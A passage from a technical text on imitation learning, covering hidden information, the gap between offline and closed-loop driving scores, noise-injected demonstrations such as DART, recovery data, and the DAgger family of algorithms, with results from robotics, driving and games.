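More demonstrator data does not help, because the model has already learned the recordings correctly. In those recordings, playing machine 3 is evidence that machine 3 is best. Every sequence of plays and payouts has some chance of appearing in the data, so coverage is not the problem either. After the same sequence, the next payout has different odds when the model chooses the actions, because the hidden fact no longer influences the choice. The recorded history is therefore not a full state as defined earlier, and the earlier bounds do not apply.

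If the demonstrator knows the hidden fact θ and labels the model's own histories, the labels contain the missing information. DAgger collects labels this way to deal with unfamiliar states, but Ortega and colleagues show that hidden information makes such labels necessary no matter how much data there is. The hidden fact causes little damage when the observations quickly reveal it.

Another option is to change the demonstrator. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) modified the usual demonstrator in the driving simulator CARLA, a program that knows the exact position and speed of every vehicle. They made it ignore road users outside the learner's camera view and drive more cautiously where the learner would be uncertain. The new dataset had the same number of recordings from the same places, and the demonstrator drove as well as before. With the learner's design unchanged, its score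 on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, which has much shorter routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

### A test for each cause

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered states | Ask the demonstrator to label states that the learner reached | The error is low on recorded states but high on unfamiliar ones |
| Misleading cue | Remove history or another suspect input and retrain | Error on recorded data rises, but performance in use improves |
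| Hidden information | Start the learner's rollouts in states from the recordings | It fails while its inputs are still familiar, and supplying the missing information helps |
| Weak model class | Measure the error on the training data | The error stays high, and a larger network reduces it |

No single test is conclusive, so the results are most useful in combination. A learner that copies its last action will also have a high error on its own states, and may fail even from a recorded starting point. Hidden information can also keep the training error high, and in that case a larger network will not reduce it. Removing history can hurt a learner that needs it, as it did in Walker2d.

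Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used several such tests on a small drone in a simulated forest. The drone's policy learned from about 5.5 million frames recorded by a demonstrator with privileged information. The median error in its commanded velocity was 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but the policy failed all 60 test missions.

The policy's inputs included the last velocity command. Replacing this command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The policy was therefore copying its last command and making almost no use of the camera image. When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead, so removing one cue may only lead a policy to rely on another.

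Training with DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%, but further rounds did not raise it any higher. The policies' error on their own states stayed near 0.5 metres per second, and the policies still copied the last command on the demonstrator's frames. Hidden information may also have contributed. Between 26% and 36% of the policies' decisions sent the drone in a direction where its camera gave no valid depth reading, compared with 3.7% for the demonstrator. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

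### How well recorded error predicts driving

Driving researchers call a test on recorded data "open-loop" and a test in which the learner controls the car "closed-loop". *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the two using 45 models trained in CARLA. Among the half with the lowest error on recorded data, the correlation between squared steering error and success in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in success.

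The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from side cameras. Both changes add views away from the demonstrator's usual path, so states missing from the original recordings probably explain part of the gap. But changing only the error measure, from squared to absolute, also raised the correlation, to 0.61. An average can hide rare but serious mistakes. Two of the models had similar average errors, yet one completed most trials and the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

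Some offline measures predicted driving performance less well in harder tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 model variants on longer CARLA routes with traffic. The two measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues on ordinary recordings had correlations of about 0.65 in that earlier work. In the harder tests, their correlations with the overall driving score were 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. In tests on small real vehicles, this weighting usually helped but was not always best.

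*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving systems and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop score. Recalculating it from the figures listed in the paper gives −0.14, and with so few systems neither value is distinguishable from zero. A measure from the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores collisions, staying on the road and progress over a four-second plan, predicted closed-loop score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Aich and colleagues found the same type of score less predictive in their own tests, so the 0.90 may not hold for other sets of models.

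Even the better measure ranked one very cautious system third on recorded data, but the system came fifth in the closed-loop driving test because that test penalises slowness. State mismatch did not cause this difference. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the change in state distribution as one of several reasons why recorded and closed-loop tests disagree. Recorded tests also penalise reasonable alternatives to the demonstrator's actions, and other road users in them do not react to the system being tested.

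Imitation can still produce good closed-loop results. After further changes to the learner and more training data, Nguyen and colleagues reached a score of 95 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. An earlier version scored 89 there but only 42 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long. The score multiplies a penalty for every infraction, so it falls on longer routes even if the rate of infractions is constant. A learner that kept 89% of its score over each 150 metres would have about 22 left after 2 kilometres. The two benchmarks also differ in their traffic situations, so a lower score on longer routes is not enough to show compounding error, where one mistake leads to another.

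## Exploratory demonstrations with correct labels

When a learner fails because its training data contain too few recoveries, one remedy is to make the demonstrator stray more often. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator does this, but its random actions are recorded as labels. Noise injection makes the demonstrator stray in the same way without adding wrong labels.

### Recording the intended action

At each step of a run with noise injection:

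1. The demonstrator observes the state s and chooses an action a.
2. The software adds a random disturbance to a, or replaces it with a random action, and executes the result.
3. The software records the pair (s, a), with the undisturbed action as the label.
4. The demonstrator continues from wherever the disturbed action has led.

When the demonstrator is a program, clean labels take no extra work. The epsilon-greedy walker in the corridor visits the same states whichever action the software records. Recording the intended actions removes all the wrong labels, so even the four examples from three rows off the middle are correct. The method also works when a person demonstrates with a joystick: the robot executes the person's command plus noise, and the software records the command without the noise.

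In the paper that contains their theorem on action chunking, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their larger noise setting changed each joint command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner performed very badly when trained on the executed actions, but training on the intended actions improved its performance.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

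An engineer still has to decide how much noise to add and, if actions have several components, how to divide it among them. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, try to make the disturbed demonstrator's mistakes resemble the learner's. They start from a bound on the mismatch. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own runs differs from its total loss on the disturbed runs by at most

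T × √(KL/2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's runs from the disturbed demonstrator's. Without noise, a greedy demonstrator gives zero probability to any run in which the learner disagrees with it, so the divergence is infinite. Random actions make it finite. The best noise setting minimises the average, over the learner's runs, of

the sum over all steps of −log P(disturbed demonstrator executes the learner's action)

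The difficulty is that the final learner's runs do not exist until after the data collection. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) therefore works in rounds:

1. Record a batch of demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train the learner on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Compare the learner's actions with the demonstrator's on the recorded states, and fit the noise to the differences.
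4. Rescale the noise to the error expected of the final learner.

With a fixed set of actions, the fit in step 3 is simple: the disturbed demonstrator should execute a wrong action as often as the learner chooses one. An epsilon-greedy policy sometimes draws the best-rated action by chance, so with A actions this means

ε = η × A/(A − 1)

For four actions and an imitation error of 3%, the exploration rate should be 4%. With continuous actions, DART uses Gaussian noise whose covariance matrix is the average of

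(L(s) − D(s)) (L(s) − D(s))ᵀ

where L(s) and D(s) are the learner's and demonstrator's actions. If most of the learner's error is in the elbow joint, most of the noise goes there too.

The corridor shows why step 4 matters. The learner that slipped upwards with probability 0.001 and never returned spent 4.9% of its steps above the middle row. The exploration rate fitted to this learner is 0.13%. A demonstrator with that rate returns immediately after each slip, so it spends about 0.03% of its steps in the row above. The learner is there roughly 150 times as often. Even when the demonstrator makes mistakes as often as the learner, it visits different states because it recovers better. Laskey and colleagues allow for this by scaling up the noise, but they have to guess by how much.

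Laskey and colleagues tested two guesses at the noise level with people. Four people taught a Toyota robot to push boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person recorded 10 undisturbed runs, then 30 more for each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time, while DART succeeded 79% of the time with three times the measured noise variance and 72% with six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for the people. With 20 tests per policy, the difference between 79% and 72% could also be due to chance, but the improvement over behaviour cloning is much larger.

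In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger, which asks the demonstrator to label states that the learner has reached. DART also disrupted the robot's performance less during data collection. In the humanoid task, its noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator.

The total amount of noise seems to matter more than how it is divided among the action components. In an appendix, Laskey and colleagues replaced the fitted noise with noise of random shape. When its total variance was 0.5, the learners did as well as with DART. Higher or lower totals could drastically increase the loss.

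### Too little noise and too much

A system whose state is a single number x shows why both extremes fail. Let the next state be 1.2x + u, so that without control x moves 20% further from zero at every step. The demonstrator chooses u = −1.2x, which brings the system to zero in one step. Each run starts at x = 2, so a run without noise goes 2, 0, 0, 0, .... The noise adds σ or −σ to each executed action with equal probability, so every state after the first in a noisy run is either σ or −σ.

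Let f(x) be the learner's action minus the demonstrator's. When the learner acts, the next state is

1.2x − 1.2x + f(x) = f(x)

Suppose training brings f to within 0.01 of zero at every recorded state, and the second derivative of f is at most 4 in absolute value. Undisturbed runs record only the states 2 and 0, so training constrains f only there. The slope of f at 0 could still be as large as 4, in which case a small disturbance would quadruple at every step.

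Disturbed runs also pin f down at σ and −σ, and this limits the slope at 0 to

0.01/σ + 2σ

The first term comes from the training error, which matters less when the recorded states are further apart. The second comes from how much f can curve between them. If all the runs are disturbed, no recorded state lies near 0, and the error there can be as large as 0.01 + 2σ².

| Noise σ | Largest possible growth of a small disturbance per step | Largest possible error at 0 if every run is disturbed |
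|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | × 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | × 0.54 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | × 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | × 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | × 1.22 | 0.73 |

At σ = 0.005, a learner that does nothing is off by only 0.006 in the disturbed states, which is within the training error, so it can still fit the data. At σ = 0.6, the recorded states are so far apart that the learner can match all of them and still behave wrongly in between. Any σ from about 0.01 to 0.49 guarantees that small disturbances shrink. Adding some undisturbed runs brings the possible error at 0 back down to 0.01 for any σ.

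### When fixed random noise is enough

DART adapts its noise over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round with fixed noise can be sufficient. In their Theorem 2, half of the runs are undisturbed. In the other half, the software adds a random vector of length at most σ to every action, with no preferred direction. The theorem has three conditions:

- The demonstrator has no randomness, acts on the current state alone, and stabilises the system, so that the effects of small disturbances fade geometrically.
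- The system also has no randomness, and the system and both policies are smooth, meaning that their slopes change at a limited rate.
- The noise σ is below a threshold that depends on this smoothness.

Under these conditions,

trajectory error ≤ constant × T × (1/σ²) × error on the recorded runs

where both errors are sums of squared distances, as in the chunking theorem. The system may be unstable when left alone, like the broom balanced on a palm. For such systems, noise injection replaces the worst-case exponential growth in error with growth proportional to T. The factor 1/σ² has the same origin as the 0.01/σ in the one-number example.

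Noise with no preferred direction works because the learner's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through its actions. Close to an undisturbed run, the deviation from that run follows

next deviation = M × deviation + B × disturbance

where M combines the system's response to its state with the demonstrator's corrections, and B is the system's response to actions. The disturbance can be noise or a learner's error, and the system responds to both in the same way. Suppose the deviation has two independent components, which the demonstrator multiplies by 0.9 and 0.1 per step. Noise with standard deviation σ in each then spreads the states by about 2.3σ along the first and 1.0σ along the second. Errors last longest along the first component, so that is where the learner most needs examples, and the noise supplies more of them there. If no action can affect some direction, the noise provides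 no data about it, but to a first approximation the learner's mistakes cannot lead there either.

Curvature in the system or the policies can still spread an error into other directions. Zhang and colleagues show that this spread is proportional to the square of the main deviation, so it stays small as long as that deviation does. Classical control theory requires data that vary in every direction, which is a much stronger condition.

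The undisturbed half of the data prevents the error at 0 in the one-number example. Zhang and colleagues prove a drift lower bound that generalizes the problem with training only on disturbed runs. For any noise σ and any limit C on curvature, there are two policies that a learner can distinguish from one undisturbed run but almost never from disturbed runs. A learner trained only on disturbed runs can therefore have a trajectory error of at least a constant times C²σ⁴, even if it fits its data perfectly. The example used noise of a fixed size, whereas noise of varying size would sometimes land close to 0 and reveal the right action. This becomes very unlikely when actions have many components, because the noise in all of them would have to be small at once.

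Including undisturbed runs lets an engineer make σ as large as the smoothness condition allows, rather than keeping it small to limit this drift. The exact mixture seems less important. On HalfCheetah, changing the share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared fixed noise with DAgger and DART, which each collected data in five rounds. The demonstrators were programs trained by trial and error, and each run lasted up to 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, large enough fixed noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure, fixed noise was more reliable than either. The researchers attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's early learners and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. They tried three noise levels on Humanoid and five on HalfCheetah, including zero, so the comparison shows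 that a good fixed level exists but not how to find it in advance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Laskey and colleagues, who found that equal noise in all directions performed badly. The difference is probably due to the amount of noise. Laskey and colleagues used a variance of 1 in every action component, which adds up to 6 for HalfCheetah and 17 for Humanoid. The largest totals that Zhang and colleagues used were 1 and about 0.06, respectively.

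### Adjusting the noise as the learner improves

A learner that makes smaller mistakes needs examples of recovery from smaller disturbances. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) base the noise on the learner's current errors and add it after recording the demonstration, so the demonstrator never has to work against it. They randomly shift recorded positions of a robot arm, calculate a smooth path from each shifted position back to the recorded movement, and use that path to label the shifted position.

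They decide how to divide the noise among the joints by comparing the learner's predicted movements with the recorded ones. To set the size of the noise, they let the learner share control with the recorded demonstration in a simulator. They repeat this with 13 different shares, measure how far the arm settles from the recorded path, and extrapolate to full control by the learner.

Their main test used a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a target through clutter. A policy trained on 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. The researchers then ran five rounds in which a path-planning program took over whenever the policy was stuck or about to collide, and added these interventions to the data. For each round, they compared training with and without noise, using the same interventions and starting policy. The table gives average success rates and expresses fixed noise as a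 multiple of the arm's typical movement per step.

| Noise | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed at 2 | 81.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Fixed at 8 | 83.9% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Fixed at 16 | 83.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Set from the learner's errors | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

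Large noise helped in the first round but did harm by the fourth. Setting the noise from the learner's errors gained an average of 2.8 percentage points over no noise. The best fixed level did about as well, so the method's benefit is that it avoids a search over noise levels. Most of the improvement between rounds came from the interventions themselves.

Wang and Kantor also ran a more realistic simulation with camera images, in which an arm had to reach a lever inside an engine. After one round, success was 68.8% with their noise and 57.4% without it, but each figure has a standard error of 4 to 6 points. In this test they shifted the recorded joint positions but left the images unchanged, so the images no longer matched the positions exactly.

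### Calculated recoveries in driving

Pomerleau also calculated recoveries after the fact, training ALVINN on shifted images with corrected steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea at NVIDIA with a much larger network. The car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded real views from off-centre positions, and software generated further shifts and rotations. The label for each altered view was the steering that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. The spread of the shifts and rotations was twice what the researchers had measured in human drivers.

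The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, especially when the shift is large, but Bojarski and colleagues found that the distortion did not cause serious problems in training. Trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the network steered for about 98% of a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. They give no results for a network trained without the altered views.

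Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did make this comparison. Their Waymo network received a top-down drawing of the road and surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so they could draw the view from a displaced position without guesswork. The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving. To create an example of recovery, they moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to swerve in the first place.

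They then started the simulated car off-centre and at the wrong angle before a bend, in 20 variations. A network trained without displaced paths recovered in none of them. With displaced paths added, it recovered only in the half with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all 20 after the researchers also added penalties for collisions, leaving the road and straying from the line of the recorded path, and reduced the weight on imitation.

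With displaced paths alone, the network still collided with a parked car in about half of the trials. The best version collided in 10%. For a random half of its training examples, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation loss but kept the penalties. The human drivers had never crashed, but some of the displaced paths ran into other vehicles, so the network could learn from the collision penalty. The best version had a larger error on ordinary recordings than the plain imitator, although it drove far better.

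All these methods need a way to calculate the right action in a displaced state. Park and Lee (2026) try to relax this requirement for robots in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* They shift the robot's recorded position and train the policy to match only the later part of the recorded movement, which leaves it free to learn its own way back in the earlier part. Ordinary input noise keeps the whole original movement as the target, so it gives the policy no example of a return. Park and Lee report better robustness across 51 simulated manipulation tasks.

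### People who demonstrate recoveries

Small displacements do not produce a dropped cup or a shirt that has slipped off its hanger. A person can demonstrate how to recover from these situations, but ordinary recordings seldom include such recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found at least one recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

Hu and colleagues collect recoveries by letting a partly trained policy run until it is about to fail. A person then takes control, moves the robot back to a familiar position, completes the current part of the task and ends the run. They argue that moving back is useful because returning to a familiar position is usually easier to learn than finishing the task from a strange one. It undoes some progress, so it would look like a mistake in a normal demonstration, but it lets the robot try again. If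 each attempt succeeds with probability 60% and the robot always gets back to a good starting position, three attempts give a success rate of 93.6%.

Five hours of data gave a 78.3% success rate at hanging a shirt with two robot arms. An earlier system had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. The robots and policies differed, so this comparison is rough. But in the newer study's own experiments, the method also did better than equal amounts of ordinary demonstrations or of interventions without the step back.

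*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) had people set up failed situations and correct them with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. This produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per hour as operating a robot remotely. A policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations of each task completed the tasks in 37.5% of trials from normal starting positions and in 0% from failed ones. Adding 300 successful human demonstrations did not improve the success rate from failed positions.

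A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so its movements are not correct labels for a robot. Mixing 300 human recoveries directly into the training data raised the success rate to only 5–10% when the robot started from failed positions in three of the tasks. Ge and colleagues therefore use the human data to learn when a correction is needed and how large it should be. They take the direction of the correction and the actual commands from a smaller set of robot recoveries. They report that this works better than either direct mixing or robot recoveries alone.

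Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures are a good substitute for real ones, because a policy may fail in ways that nobody thought to stage. As a compromise, *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) uses a second policy to disturb the robot while a person operates it. The second policy learns during data collection which disturbances affect success most.

In simulation, programs can both cause failures and correct them. *ARSTAG* (2026) describes a system that displaces the arm or makes it miss its grasp, then has a planning program with full access to the simulation's state finish the task. The system in *CroSTAta* (2025) gives the demonstrator false object positions for several steps, then lets it recover. Both systems exclude the induced mistakes from the training labels, for the same reason that noise injection records the intended action.

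### Limits of disturbed demonstrations

Disturbing a run can be dangerous even when the labels are correct. In the corridor with cliffs, the epsilon-greedy walker still falls in almost every run. Zhang and colleagues had to limit the noise on Humanoid because the figure kept falling over. At their highest noise setting, early falls lost them about a fifth of the possible data. They also caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for robots doing very dexterous work. Contact with objects is also a problem because the theorem assumes smoothness, and forces change abruptly when a hand touches a cup.

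Noise can also change how the demonstrator behaves. The analysis of DART assumes that people choose the same actions with noise as without it, an assumption that Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold. A person who feels the robot shaking may slow down or overcorrect. A different problem arises when the demonstrator relies on memory, as in the noise test by Zeng and colleagues. The intended action may then fit what the demonstrator remembers but be wrong for the state the learner sees.

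Finally, a skilled demonstrator limits how far the noise can push a run. If the effect of each disturbance shrinks by 10% per step and no disturbance exceeds 0.05, the run stays within 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 of the undisturbed one, however long the recording. A learner that ends up further away, perhaps after a series of similar mistakes, again has no labels for the states it is in.

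## Collecting labels on the learner's own states

Adding noise to demonstrations only approximates the states a learner will reach. A more direct method is to let the learner act, then ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the learner reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this idea into the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm in 2011, improving on three earlier algorithms that trained partly on the learner's own states.

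### SEARN, forward training and SMILe

Daumé, Langford and Marcu published SEARN in 2009 for problems with several linked outputs, such as reading the letters of a word one after another. SEARN starts with the demonstrator's policy. In each round it trains a new policy on the states the current policy reaches, and the learner becomes a random mixture of all the policies so far.

Forward training, one of two algorithms Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, learns a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the demonstrator's actions in the starting states, the second from the demonstrator's actions in the states the first policy leads to, and so on. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will meet when acting, so there is no mismatch. But a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the learner can't complete a run until the last one is trained.

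Their other algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), uses a random mixture like SEARN's but with different weights. In round n, it moves probability α(1 − α)^(n−1) from the demonstrator to the newest policy, which leaves the demonstrator with a (1 − α)^n share of the actions. At the end, SMILe removes the demonstrator and rescales the other weights.

Ross and colleagues point out that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others, which can make the learner unstable. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, SMILe's final learner takes 11% of its actions from its first policy, which was trained only on the demonstrator's runs, and 1.5% from its last.

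### The DAgger loop

DAgger keeps all the data instead of all the policies:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial learner.
2. In round i, carry out one or more runs. At each step the demonstrator chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the current learner chooses it.
3. Ask the demonstrator for its action in every state reached, whichever of the two was acting.
4. Add these labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
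5. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation.

The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. It can then drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Shrinking it gradually can help because early learners make many mistakes and waste labels on states that a better learner would never visit.

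While β is above 0, the demonstrator still influences which states come up. The chance that it acts at least once in a run is at most T × β, so the states are close to the learner's own only when β is well below 1/T. The theory requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

### Why retraining on everything works

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must commit to a choice in each round before seeing how it will be scored. Let π_i be the learner in round i and ℓ_i(π) the average loss of a policy π on the states from that round. The average regret after N rounds is

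(1/N) × [ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − the lowest value of (1/N) × [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)] for any single policy π

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as N grows. With β = 0, ℓ_i(π_i) is the learner's loss on its own states, which behaviour cloning cannot measure. The first term is the average of these losses, and at least one learner does no worse than the average. That learner therefore satisfies

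loss on its own states ≤ loss of the best single policy on all the collected states + average regret

DAgger's retraining rule is called follow-the-leader because it always picks the policy that would have done best so far. Its regret depends on how much each retraining reduces the loss on the latest round's states. Round i contributes only a fraction 1/i of the data, so the policy changes less and less. If the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches), total regret over N rounds grows only like log N, and average regret falls like log N / N. A learner that trained on only the latest round could keep fixing one fault while reintroducing another.

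Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, so this reasoning can serve as a guide for them but does not guarantee a good learner. It also shows only that one of the N learners is good, so the last step of DAgger compares them.

### The bound and the corridor

The recoverability bound, which limits the extra cost to μ × T × η_L, now applies directly, because DAgger trains on the learner's own states, where η_L is measured. If the training loss is never below the error rate, DAgger's best learner satisfies

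J(L) − J(D) ≤ μ × T × (η_best + average regret)

where η_best is the loss of the best single policy on all the collected states. Ross and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, about μT rounds are enough to reduce the regret's contribution to a constant. This assumes unlimited runs in each round. With one or a few runs per round, their general bound requires a number of rounds proportional to μ²T².

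In the corridor, the learner trained on greedy data slipped upwards with probability 0.001 and never returned, losing an average of 4.9 steps out of 100. If DAgger lets this learner act for 1,000 runs, about 4,900 of the recorded states will be one row above the middle, and the demonstrator will label all of them "down". If the retrained learner steps back correctly but still errs in 0.1% of the states it visits, then with μ = 2 it will lose at most 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 steps. Its actual loss would be about 0.1 steps.

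An epsilon-greedy demonstrator with ε = 0.1 provides a similar number of off-row states, but half of them are below the middle row, where this learner never goes. DAgger collects no labels there unless a later learner starts to slip downwards. However, it cannot collect labels for mistakes the learner has not yet made. With only ten runs in a round, there is a 37% chance that the learner never slips and the round adds nothing new.

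With a cliff on either side of the middle row, μ is 100 and the bound becomes T² × η_L. The demonstrator can still label states at the bottom of a cliff, but those labels are useless.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times per second from a screen image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

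Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 20 rounds, SMILe's learner still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's learner almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. All the methods used the same type of controller, so the cloned learner's failures were not due to a weak model class.

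The second test was Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw a simplified grid of Mario's surroundings and its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings had no examples of what to do there. With the iterative methods, the learner reached those positions, received labels for them and learned to get free. DAgger did better than SMILe and every tested version of SEARN.

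The choice of β also affected results in this game. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's learner travelled 2,980 units on average when β dropped to 0 after the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small gain came from the planner occasionally freeing a stuck Mario, which made the data more varied. Learning was much slower when β shrank by only 10% per round, and the planner was still choosing 14% of the actions in the twentieth round.

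The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. Behaviour cloning, which trained with the correct previous letter, identified 83.6% of letters, and DAgger identified 85.5%. A learner that ignored the previous letter identified 82%. The learner's output affected only a small part of its next input, so there was less mismatch to fix.

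### Planners that can answer anywhere

DAgger needs a demonstrator that is available throughout training and can label states it did not reach itself. Planning programs suit this role because they can start from any state of a simulator. They are also worth copying because they are often too slow for real-time use.

*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) trained a network to imitate UCT, a planner that tries out thousands of continuations before each move. The planner took seconds to choose an action, while the network took about a ten-thousandth of a second. One version of the network trained on 800 games played by the planner. Another first trained on 200 of the planner's games, then played three batches of 200 games itself, with 5% random actions. The planner labelled every state in those games, and the network retrained after each batch. The table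 compares average scores.

| Game | Trained on the planner's games only | Retrained on its own games | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Retraining raised the score by between 8% and 23% in four games and made almost no difference in the other three. Both networks learned from 800 games, so the gains probably came from which states the data contained. When the networks always took their highest-rated action, retraining raised the Breakout score from 269 to 380, close to the planner's score.

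In Space Invaders, both networks scored less than a third as much as the planner. Hidden information may be part of the reason. The only randomness in these games is in the starting state, which the planner can read from the emulator, so it can predict events that appear random from the last four frames, which are all the network receives. Labels on the network's own states do not supply the missing information.

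In *MPC-Net*, Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020) used a similar approach to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walk. Their demonstrator was a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next few moments of movement. During training, they moved the simulated robot with a weighted average of the controller's and learner's commands, gradually shifting the weight from the controller to the learner.

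The learner needed less than ten minutes of simulated walking data to control the real robot in two gaits. It computed each command in 0.125 milliseconds, compared with 38 milliseconds for the controller. Carius and colleagues did not test the mixing separately, so its contribution is unclear. They found that without extra training states close to the controller's path, the policy reacted too strongly to small deviations and made the real robot oscillate.

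Even a planner cannot label every state. Carius and colleagues note that their method cannot learn in regions where the optimisation fails to find a solution. A learner that strays far enough may reach such a region and get no labels where it most needs them.

### When the demonstrator's answer is a poor lesson

An action that is right for the demonstrator may be wrong for the learner. Suppose two paths lead to a goal, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one inland. A demonstrator that never slips takes the edge, and its labels train the learner to do the same. A learner that slips once in a thousand steps might do better inland, but it can't learn this from the demonstrator's labels, however many it collects.

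The demonstrator may also act on information that the learner lacks, which may be one reason further rounds of DAgger stopped helping Lee's drone. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, compared demonstrators that differed in what they knew. The task was to assign patients to physicians as requests arrived at random. One kind of demonstrator knew all future arrivals, another planned as if there were no uncertainty, and a third planned for a range of possible futures.

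DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the demonstrator had full information about the future. For the other two kinds, a single round of ordinary imitation generalised well. The best learners came from demonstrators that planned for a range of futures, so choosing a suitable demonstrator worked better here than repeatedly querying an unsuitable one. Gawas and colleagues also found that the demonstrator need not be optimal. Letting the solver stop within 2% of the optimum roughly halved the computation and gave solutions of comparable quality.

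### Learning from costs instead of labels

DAgger's labels show which action the demonstrator prefers but not how much worse the others are. Ross and Bagnell addressed this with AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which they introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). After a first round in which the demonstrator acts, it collects each training example as follows:

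1. Let the current learner act until a randomly chosen time t.
2. In the state s reached at that time, try an action a.
3. Let the demonstrator finish the run, and add up the costs from time t onwards. Call the total Q.
4. Store s, t, a and Q with the examples from earlier rounds.

The next learner trains on all the examples to choose actions with a low Q. If the demonstrator can estimate Q itself, it does not have to finish the run.

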